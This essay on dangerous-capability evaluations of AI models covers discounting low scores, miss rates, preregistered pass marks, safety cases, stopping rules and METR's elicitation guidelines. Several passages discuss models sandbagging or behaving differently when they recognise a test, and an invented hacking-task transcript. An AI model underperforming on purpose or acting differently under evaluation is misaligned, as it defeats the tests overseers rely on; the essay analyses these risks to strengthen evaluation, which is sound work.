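It is harder to check whether the model tried. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a dispute about this. Google DeepMind had argued from evaluations that a model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to scheme against its developers. As part of their review, the outside reviewers built a case against that argument. They objected that the awareness tests were narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and that DeepMind had given "no proof of absence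 of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance).

DeepMind could answer the first two complaints with broader and more varied tests. The demand for proof that the model was not sandbagging is closer to what the critics of discounting fear, because a model that hides its ability can score the same as a model that has none. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. Their conclusion requires other kinds of evidence as well, but it is compatible with giving the scores some weight.

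Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, tried to separate good excuses from bad ones. He imagined an astronomer whose newly found planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer blames the pull of another, unseen planet. When a bigger telescope finds nothing, he blames a cloud of dust, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field. Lakatos thought such repairs could be legitimate, since astronomers found Neptune by blaming an unseen planet. He called a line of research progressive when its repairs led to predictions of new facts, some of which came true, and degenerating when they only explained away the latest failure.

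By this standard, OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold was good, because OpenAI predicted that fixing the memory faults would raise the score, and it did. METR's discount of o1's scores was respectable too, because METR made a forecast that someone could have checked. An evaluator reasons like the imaginary astronomer if they respond to each failed month of elicitation by saying that the right scaffold may take another month.

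Lakatos set no time limit, though. He allowed that a degenerating line of research might recover, so an evaluator cannot use his standard to decide when to stop. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that elicitation has no clear stopping point.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, offers a more usable standard. Limited data can almost never refute a statistical claim outright, so she asks how likely the test was to expose an error if there was one. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) traces her work to Popper's idea that science advances through tests that can expose errors.

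*Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book that Mayo edited with the economist Aris Spanos, quotes parts of their definition of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would have been very unlikely to agree so well if it were false. A low score agrees with the hypothesis that a model lacks some capability. How severe the test was depends on the miss rate, which is the probability that the model would have scored low if it had the capability. A test with a 5% miss rate is fairly severe, while one with a 95% miss rate hardly tests the hypothesis, even if the evaluators worked on it for months.

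Severity is a property of a particular test procedure, so it supports only narrow conclusions. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo's tests warrant only local claims, limited to specific experimental contexts. In AI evaluation, a local claim would be that this model, with this scaffold and budget, cannot complete this task. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who reports a capability without reporting how it was elicited is only making a claim about a testing configuration.

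A safety decision usually depends on many local claims all being true, and critics of Mayo have pointed out that a conjunction is less probable than its parts. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. An evaluator can therefore accept every null result and still have reasonable doubts about the model as a whole.

### If a high score would count, a low one must too

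Nothing so far refutes step 3. Elementary probability does.

Let *D* mean that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* that it gets a high score and *L* that it gets a low one. Before the test, the evaluator's probability for *D* has to equal the average of the probabilities that would follow the two results, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(*D*) = P(*H*) × P(*D* given *H*) + P(*L*) × P(*D* given *L*)

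If one number in an average is above the average, another must be below it. So if a high score would raise the probability that the model has the capability, a low score must lower it, as long as both results were possible. Rearranging the equation shows by how much:

P(*D*) − P(*D* given *L*) = [P(*H*) ÷ P(*L*)] × [P(*D* given *H*) − P(*D*)]

An evaluator who would restrict a model because of a high score therefore cannot coherently treat a low score as no evidence at all. Step 1 is also false as stated, because a low score gives some support to safety even when nobody knows whether the elicitation was sufficient. This requires only that a capable model was more likely to score high than an incapable one.

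Evaluators may still throw out a run completely if they discover that the tool crashed before the first command. The agent could not have scored high in that run, so the run didn't test its ability.

An evaluator can still coherently discount a low score in part, and the discount can be large. Suppose the evaluator starts at a probability of 20%, and a high score would be conclusive but has only a 1% chance of occurring. A low score then reduces the probability by (1 ÷ 99) × 80 points, or about 0.8 of a point, to 19.2%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. Many real null results may be like this. If nobody expected GPT-6 Astra to solve any of Irregular's Elite challenges, its score of zero on them should not have changed anyone's mind much.

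Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how serious this problem is for rare harms. She considers a test of 520 separate prompts and two possible models, one that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and a safer one that does so half as often. The worse model would be 77% as likely as the safer one to give no harmful answers. If the evaluator initially thought there was a 20% chance that the tested model was the worse one, a spotless result would lower that only to about 16%. Kaur also considers whether a model could produce a rare harmful output under any elicitation procedure at all. This is the problem of Popper's Latin formula in terms of probability, because a null result barely separates the two hypotheses, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

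Skilled elicitation can provide much stronger evidence in Kaur's framework. If a campaign by experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure should lower an evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to below 3%. That failure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a test like the one above. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Kaur also counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial.

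The same arithmetic can also justify trusting a failure and discounting a pass. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence observed that with the usual tests for biological weapons, an AI that fails is "probably safe", while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. This makes sense if the test is easy. Suppose 99% of capable models pass it, and so do 80% of incapable ones. If the probability that a model is capable is 20% before the test, a failure lowers it to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to about 24%. On a very hard test, a pass is more informative than a failure.

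The post's example shows how the miss rate can undermine this. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that AIs did much worse than PhD-level researchers at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. In the post's hypothetical, a company takes this result as a reason to release its model. According to a footnote, only the human participants could use tools.

Sandbagging complicates this. If a test has only two possible results and the high one would raise the probability of danger, the low one must lower it. If a test has many possible scores and some would raise that probability, at least one other must lower it, but it need not be the lowest score. A strong model that suddenly fails tasks its weaker predecessor completed easily may well deserve more suspicion than one with a middling score.

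### What different miss rates do to a 20% suspicion

A numerical example can show how much a low score should reassure an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model without the capability would get a low score 95% of the time and a high score the other 5%, through luck, cheating or a grading error.

Picture 1,000 such models, of which 200 have the capability. If the miss rate is 50%, 100 of those 200 score low. So do 760 of the 800 incapable ones. That makes 860 low scores, and 100 of them, or about 12%, come from capable models. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

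P(capable given a low score) = (0.2 × miss rate) ÷ (0.2 × miss rate + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Miss rate | Chance of the capability after a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | about 12% | about 71% |
| 5% | about 1.3% | about 83% |

In the top row, capable and incapable models score low equally often, so neither a low score nor a high one is informative. Anyone who ignores low scores for this reason has to ignore high ones too. In the bottom row, a low score removes most of the evaluator's suspicion. The model and the evaluator's initial suspicion are the same in every row, and only the miss rate differs.

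None of the low scores could bring the probability to zero unless the miss rate were zero. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. That is probably true, but the tests can still be informative. Many people would act differently if the probability fell from 20% to 1.3%.

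Step 4 therefore depends on what "shown to be safe" means. If it means certainty, the rule restricts every model, and the same standard would ban every drug and aircraft. If it means a probability of danger below 5%, then in this example the rule allows a low-scoring model whenever the miss rate is 20% or less. An evaluator who started with a 50% suspicion instead would need a miss rate of 5% or less. The starting suspicion and the acceptable risk matter a great deal, and people will argue about both whatever the test is, but the miss rate is specific to discounting.

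Safety margins don't solve this problem. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart by proposing that decision-makers treat scores as lower bounds and leave a conservative margin above them. This partially discounts the scores, which is sensible enough. But a margin protects people only if it exceeds how much better elicitation could raise the score, and someone still has to estimate how often the margin would be too small.

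Repeating the test lowers one part of the miss rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a statistical hypothesis and work out when a series of independent attempts supports the claim that the success rate is below some safety limit. They found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests with too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims. They also propose a procedure that checks results as they come in, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. To conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 12%, the rate at which the agent finishes the 20-step task, an evaluator would need 24 failures in a row, not ten.

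Running a test more times does not fix a faulty set-up. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault in the scaffold makes the task impossible for any model, and that otherwise a capable model succeeds in 12% of runs. The miss rate (the chance that a capable model never succeeds) is about 50% after ten runs and 33% after 24, and it never drops below 30%. If the evaluator initially puts the chance that the model has the capability at 20%, that estimate falls to about 12% after ten runs without a success and 8% after 24, then levels off at just over 7%. To lower it further, the evaluator has to work on the scaffold.

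A critic can still object that the same problem now applies to the miss rate, because the evaluator chooses it. Someone who wants to restrict a model can assert, without evidence, that the test misses 95% of capable models.

But that assertion, unlike "some elicitation would reveal it", can be tested. If it is right, about 19 out of 20 reference models known to have the capability should score low in the same set-up. If 15 score high, the evaluator has to lower the estimate or explain why the new model is different. It may really be different. Kaur warns that if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation, results from the reference models will make the procedure look better than it is. The two sides would then at least be arguing about a measurement. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish how often their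 procedures elicit the capability from them.

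## Stating in advance which results would reassure

If nobody has decided in advance what a low score would mean, an evaluator can nearly always find a reason to discount it, and a developer a reason to be satisfied with it. Both have less room to do this if they write down beforehand which results would reassure them. Medical researchers already register their plans before a drug trial. Kaur recounts how failures such as thalidomide led to this requirement and to the rule that trials must be large enough to detect harm.

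*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives an invented example of a developer stating in advance which result would reassure. The developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Science undergraduates score 60% on this test, and its multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with a real experiment, so a model that can't match the undergraduates is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to further testing.

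### What the statement has to fix

The statement first has to specify who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and with what resources, because a score that is reassuring about misuse by amateurs may mean little about misuse by a government laboratory.

The developer then has to specify the task and the pass mark together, because a small change to the task can make the mark meaningless. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a case from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement.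 A developer who had promised to worry about any score above 50% would have worried about o3 on the easier version but not on the harder one.

The advance statement also needs to specify the elicitation precisely. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report the prompts, tools, scaffold and further training they used, along with limits on time and tokens. If the statement leaves these open, a doubter can always blame them afterwards for a weak score. The statement also needs to fix the number of runs, because otherwise someone could stop testing when the results suit them.

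Finally, whoever writes the statement has to commit to a specific action after each possible result, including a middling one. Writing "We would take this seriously" is not enough, because it doesn't specify an action.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Safety cases are the most developed form of advance statement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start the safety case when they start developing the system and update it until they retire the system, so they write much of the argument before the test results exist.

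An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which holds that a system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Some of these arguments need no test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that anyone who knows how OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was built can conclude that it cannot process audio. But most inability arguments depend on null results.

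Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how such an argument might go for hacking. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until they reach claims that a test result can support:

1. **Choose a threat.** Their example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. This person wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise them to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.
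2. **Choose tasks that stand in for the threat.** Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
3. **Set the pass mark.** Ideally, real non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only an internet search to help them. The argument fails if the model reaches the apprentices' level.
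4. **Decide how to run the test.** The model might work alone, with occasional human hints, or as an assistant to a person.
5. **Run it, and show that the elicitation was good enough.**

Goemans and colleagues define ordinary under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the attacker in question could foreseeably manage. That standard is fairly modest for the data analyst with $1,000 and very demanding for a government that might spend up to $1 billion on an operation. Once the developer has named the attacker, a critic who wants to discount the result has to suggest something that this attacker might do and the evaluators did not.

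The template also includes "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. One example is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly at. Another is that hostile governments may have private collections of software flaws and could train the model on them. If both sides agree on a list of defeaters before the test, an evaluator who later discounts the score for a reason on the list is keeping to the agreement. An evaluator can still raise a new reason, but has to explain why nobody thought of it earlier.

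Two further documents cover what happens if the argument no longer holds after release. One sets out how the developer will revise the safety case when the threats change, and the other how the developer will take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template is only a proof of concept. It assumes, for instance, that inadequate effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test might fail to bring out a model's full abilities. It also treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in later versions.

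Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates them as potentially strong if the developer can show a large safety margin, but says they scale poorly to more capable systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities, and its developer could then not honestly argue that it lacked them. The leading models have reached this point in hacking, since OpenAI itself rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The template is now more useful for weaker models, and its structure could also be used for abilities that the best models still seem to lack.

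### How many failures are enough

Agent runs are slow and expensive, so evaluators often do only a few. In one round of testing, AISI gave a version of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, ten attempts at each of two cyber ranges. The model solved The Last Ones six times and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, three times. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, which would have left Cooling Tower unsolved.

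To work out what a series of failures does exclude, suppose that a model succeeds on each run with probability *p*₀, and that the runs are independent. It fails *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less and the model does fail every run, the evaluator can exclude a success rate of *p*₀ or more at 95% confidence. The condition is:

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Ten failures exclude only success rates above about 26%. It takes 59 to exclude a rate of 5%, and 299 to exclude 1%. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, *n* failures exclude rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

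"95% confidence" describes the test procedure. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 59 runs less than one time in 20, so the test is fairly severe in Mayo's sense. The probability that the model's rate is below 5% also depends on how suspicious the evaluator was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A rate of 1% may sound harmless, but an attacker who can try 100 times at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The last column of this table gives that chance for the highest rate that each series of failures leaves open:

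| Runs, all failures | Rates excluded at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 59 | 5% and above | 99% |
| 299 | 1% and above | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above | 10% |
| 5,841 | About 0.05% and above | 5% |

The pass mark should therefore depend on the threat. 59 runs without a success offer almost no reassurance if one success would be a disaster and the attacker can try 100 times unnoticed, but they may be plenty if the first failed attempt would alert the defenders. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with 50 million tokens. At that price, 5,841 runs on a single task would cost about $58,000. A leading AI company could pay that for the few tasks that matter most, though probably not for every task it tests.

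For the rarest harms, no affordable number of runs is enough. Kaur compares a dangerous model with one that does harm half as often. If the dangerous model gives harmful answers less than about 14 times in a million, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds that the tested model is the dangerous one. Kaur thinks an evaluator in this position should declare that a clean result cannot settle the matter, and name the other evidence they will rely on. This seems right, and it partly answers the unfalsifiability objection. A developer may dislike hearing beforehand that no score on a test will count, but can then stop paying for the test and look for better evidence.

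### Stopping rules, repeated tasks and several capabilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover series in which the model sometimes succeeds. This matters because a test that requires 59 failures in 59 runs can also reject safe models. If a success rate of 0.5% is acceptable, the test would still reject a model with that rate about a quarter of the time, because the model would succeed at least once. An evaluator can avoid most of these false alarms by planning 124 runs and allowing up to two successes. This still excludes a success rate of 5%, and the acceptable model passes more than 97% of the time.

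A sequential test of the kind Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend can reach a similar standard with fewer runs. After every run, the evaluator compares how likely the results so far would be at success rates of 5% and 0.5%, and stops when they are 19 times more likely at one rate than at the other. The test ends in favour of the acceptable rate, 0.5%, after 64 straight failures. One success offsets about 50 failures, and two successes within the first 37 runs end the test in favour of 5%. A model with the acceptable rate needs about 80 runs on average instead of 124.

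The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule before starting. Otherwise, an evaluator who wants 59 failures in a row could restart the count after each success, blaming the success on a leaked answer or a lucky guess. If the model really succeeds 5% of the time, this will produce 59 straight failures after about 390 runs on average, and a report that mentions only those 59 will look sound. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Like any written rule, it means the decision to stop isn't left to someone who may be hoping for a particular answer.

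The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but real tests often repeat similar tasks. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator should divide the number of prompts by 1.9. Then 299 clean prompts count as only about 157 independent ones, and exclude a rate of about 1.9% instead of 1%. The problem can be much worse in agent tests, which often consist of a few tasks run many times. If an agent either always solves a given task or never does, running ten tasks six times each provides ten independent results, not 60.

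Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each with a success rate of exactly 5%, and an evaluator tests each one with 59 runs, that chance is about 39%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for this. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten tests, so each ability needs 104 runs without a success instead of 59.

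None of these corrections makes up for poor elicitation. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator could give Mythos Preview 299 attempts with 10 million tokens each, see them all fail, and correctly exclude a success rate of 1% *at that budget*. With more tokens, the same model solved the range in six of ten attempts. The evaluator therefore has to state in advance which set-ups the conclusion covers and why an attacker would not have a better one.

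### What companies have stated

In 2025, the leading AI companies mostly did not say which results would have worried them. This is Stein-Perlman's main complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which reviews three companies' biology and hacking tests. OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous hacking skills because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing the model to human experts or saying which results would change its conclusion. It also gave no thresholds for its hacking tests, though Stein-Perlman thought those scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right.

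Anthropic published thresholds for many tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests mattered to its decision. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic had written of an earlier model that one biology benchmark had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. Its next report described its new models as below the threshold on that benchmark and did not mention the earlier judgment. A registered statement would have made that change much easier to notice.

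An older rule of Anthropic's was closer to what Stein-Perlman wants. The company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that someone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. The pass mark therefore already allowed for gains from better elicitation. Ten tries are rather few for this purpose, however, because an evaluator would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once.

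Reed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more systematically by comparing reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. None stated concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's abilities, and none fully described the elicitation. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed, so they had not broken any promise, and one of STREAM's authors led the comparison. Still, Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

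Some later statements are better. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, which gives outsiders a number to dispute. But turning a capability threshold into a score is difficult, and *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an earlier checklist for AI companies that includes this step, describes it as hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that thresholds can be abstract, and that evaluators have to use substitute tasks because they can't watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon. They also can't test constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between tests.

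### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had more experience than most with advance commitments, having worked under its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In February 2026, it explained that it was restructuring the policy because the levels it had set in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it was unclear whether they had crossed it.

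Biology was Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty also made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

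This is a serious problem for advance statements, although it arose from high scores rather than discounted low ones. STREAM's invented example has the same gap. A score below 60% is reassuring and a higher one leads to further testing, but there is no rule for what happens if that testing is inconclusive. A better statement would define a third range for inconclusive results and set a default response, with a date by which it takes effect. Anthropic in effect had a default, since it added the safeguards while it was unsure. Whether that default is right depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof, but any default stated beforehand is easier to criticise than one chosen after the results.

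Anthropic's account also suggests that the advance statements did some good. The company had relied on easy tests for reassurance, and it accepted that the reassurance was gone when its models began to pass them. But the thresholds did not provide a result that would convince anyone outside the company. The revised policy relies more on public goals that Anthropic grades itself against, and on risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The writers of such reports can consider more evidence than a single pass mark takes into account, but the conclusions depend more on their judgment.

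### When claims are too vague to check

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies and evaluators are ready for formal verification. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. She would rather see companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence, and publish as much of it as they can, than have auditors check existing claims.

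Cotra thinks publication would let competitors learn from one another's methods and bring in scientists who gain less from fast AI development than the companies' staff do. It would also expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators, because readers could check whether the evidence supported their conclusions. She admits that full openness is impossible. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

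Cotra wants investigators to form hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them. This limits what evaluators can state in advance, because they cannot set a pass mark for a question they have not yet thought of. The problem is greater for loss of control than for a specific skill. For example, the claim "This model cannot bring a data analyst up to the level of an apprentice hacker" is precise enough to test now. Evaluators could use exploratory work to find out which tasks matter, then state their pass marks before testing the next model.

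Publishing the evidence doesn't replace stating the pass mark in advance. Two readers with full access to 59 failed runs can still disagree about whether 59 was enough, and each can pick a standard that suits them. They would have less room to do so if they had committed to one before seeing the results.

Companies have one fair reason not to publish their statements beforehand. The details might help an attacker or let test questions leak into training data. McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body that publicly vouches for them. METR may now be a suitable body for Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic could give METR its pass marks,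 elicitation plan and stopping rule before each round of tests, and METR could then report whether the company had kept to them.

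## Fixed standards for how hard evaluators must try

A company can follow a preregistered elicitation plan and still learn very little if the plan was weak. An effort norm guards against this by setting a minimum amount of elicitation.

When there is a fixed standard for elicitation, an outsider who reads the test records can usually tell whether the evaluators met it, even though nobody can be sure that more elicitation would not have raised the score. If the evaluators met the standard, anyone who still wants to discount the score has to argue that the standard is too weak. That criticism applies to every model tested the same way, so it is awkward for critics to raise it only against a model they already want to restrict.

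### Four kinds of norm

The easiest norm to check is a fixed procedure that lists the tools, scaffold, token budget and steps for handling failures. But a procedure that suits one model can handicap another, as METR found with o1-preview. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always score every model the same way, but let prompts and settings vary when they want to know the best a model can do.

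Evaluators can also match their effort to that of a likely attacker. In its April 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind described the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. However, it saw no clear limit on how much elicitation to do, because there is always another way to improve a model's performance. A cautious evaluator could put in more effort than the attacker, after allowing for the quality of the work. DeepMind thought this was probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety, and it left the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

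Whether DeepMind is right depends on the attacker. A leading AI company could easily outspend the data analyst with $1,000 when testing, which would end any argument about whether its effort matched the attacker's closely enough. It cannot outspend a hostile government, so it needs some protection against that threat besides a low test score.

A norm can instead require the best publicly known methods. Evaluators then don't have to guess what an attacker might do, and a critic can point to a specific method that they left out. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, complained that METR was not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, and so could not show how good AI had become at software engineering. METR's own trial of Claude Code addresses this complaint for Opus 4.5, but the post suggested that the newer Opus 4.6 might solve METR's whole benchmark when run in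 Claude Code. The obvious weakness of such a norm is that it leaves out secret methods.

Finally, evaluators can agree to keep increasing their effort until scores level off. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A plateau like this shows that more tokens will not help much, but a different adjustment still might, as the memory settings did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

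### METR's 2024 guidelines

In March 2024, METR published elicitation guidelines that combine several of these ideas in one procedure. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work. According to METR's *Resources*, a collection of test materials that includes the guidelines, a small team experienced in such evaluations could hopefully finish the procedure within a month.

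The evaluators begin with basic elicitation, which means giving the model some training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, along with the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of a long task. If the model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics such as using its tools in the right format, the evaluators have more elicitation to do before the test. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best.

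They then read through the failures and sort them into three categories:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for example, or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or lose track of information from earlier in the task.
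- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task in question that may cause trouble on others.

METR suggests recognising a spurious failure of behaviour partly by whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and whether it tends to recur in the same direction. For example, if a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, the failure is probably spurious, but it is more likely to be real if the model misjudges difficulty in both directions.

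The evaluators make most of their improvements on a development set, which is a group of tasks kept separate from the final test. They have to fix every spurious failure there and try in good faith to fix the real failures and tradeoffs. They can stop working on the real failures and tradeoffs when they have dealt with all the major types, or when they have dealt with the five most important causes and new types keep appearing. METR does not explain why it chose five.

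In the final test, evaluators still correct spurious failures and any other type they decided earlier to patch. They can repair the fault and either rerun the task or continue from the same point, or they can count the run as a success. All other failures stand. This procedure quite strongly favors the hypothesis that the model is capable, which is sensible if missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake.

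An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts. Every failed run should have a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer should confirm that the failure is of a type the evaluators were allowed to leave unfixed. The reviewer should also look for warning signs. If a model often fails even the easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If it does much better on the development set than on the test, the evaluators may have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. If the score falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, they may be gaming the test.

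At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added is large enough. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. The evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce such a gain. Ideally, a second team later tries to beat the score, and someone compares the projected abilities with what agents turn out to do.

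The declaration is a good answer to the unfalsifiability objection because it makes a limited claim that a second team can show to be wrong. It is much less certain that the rest of the procedure works. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet used the procedure for a full evaluation, or shown by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct and behave as it expected. METR also warned that the result will be too low if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure, and too high if the evaluators treat real failures as spurious.

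### Sorting the failures in one transcript

An invented example shows how much depends on the sorting. An agent has to copy a payroll file from a server in a simulated company network, on a budget of 5 million tokens. The evaluators find four problems:

| What happens | Type | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, so the agent never learns which server to look for | Spurious | Fix the bug and start again |
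| The agent gets into the network, then stops to wait for someone's approval | Spurious | Tell it that nobody will reply, and continue |
| It reads every document on the first machine and checks each conclusion twice, which uses up 4 million tokens | Tradeoff | Depends on an earlier decision |
| It misunderstands how the server stores passwords and repeats a hopeless attack until the tokens run out | Real | Leave the failure as it is |

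The first two are easy to classify. The last one is open to dispute, because a single sentence in the prompt about how this server stores passwords would probably have corrected the agent. METR treats a failure as spurious if the model lacks a fact that would help on nearly every task, such as today's date or how its scaffold works, and as real if it lacks a hint that helps on only one task. Evaluators following this rule cannot discount a low score just because such a hint would have changed it.

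The agent's excessive care is harder to deal with. Telling it to hurry would help here but might make it careless elsewhere. METR gives evaluators two options for such tradeoffs. They can patch them during the test, or they can make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and then treat any that remain as real. A team that chose to patch might restore the 4 million tokens, which would leave the agent 5 million for the password problem instead of 1 million. It might then notice its mistake and get the file. A team that took the other option would record a failure. Both teams would have followed the guidelines, so a reviewer would have to accept both results.

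Evaluators choose between these options while working on the development set, so they can't pick whichever gives the result they want on this transcript. But a developer that wants its model to look harmless can choose the less generous option every time, unless a stricter norm removes the choice.

### What METR does now

METR's later evaluations keep parts of this procedure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had not distorted the comparison between the two models. METR warned that the correction was highly biased because it had looked for faults only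 in failed runs.

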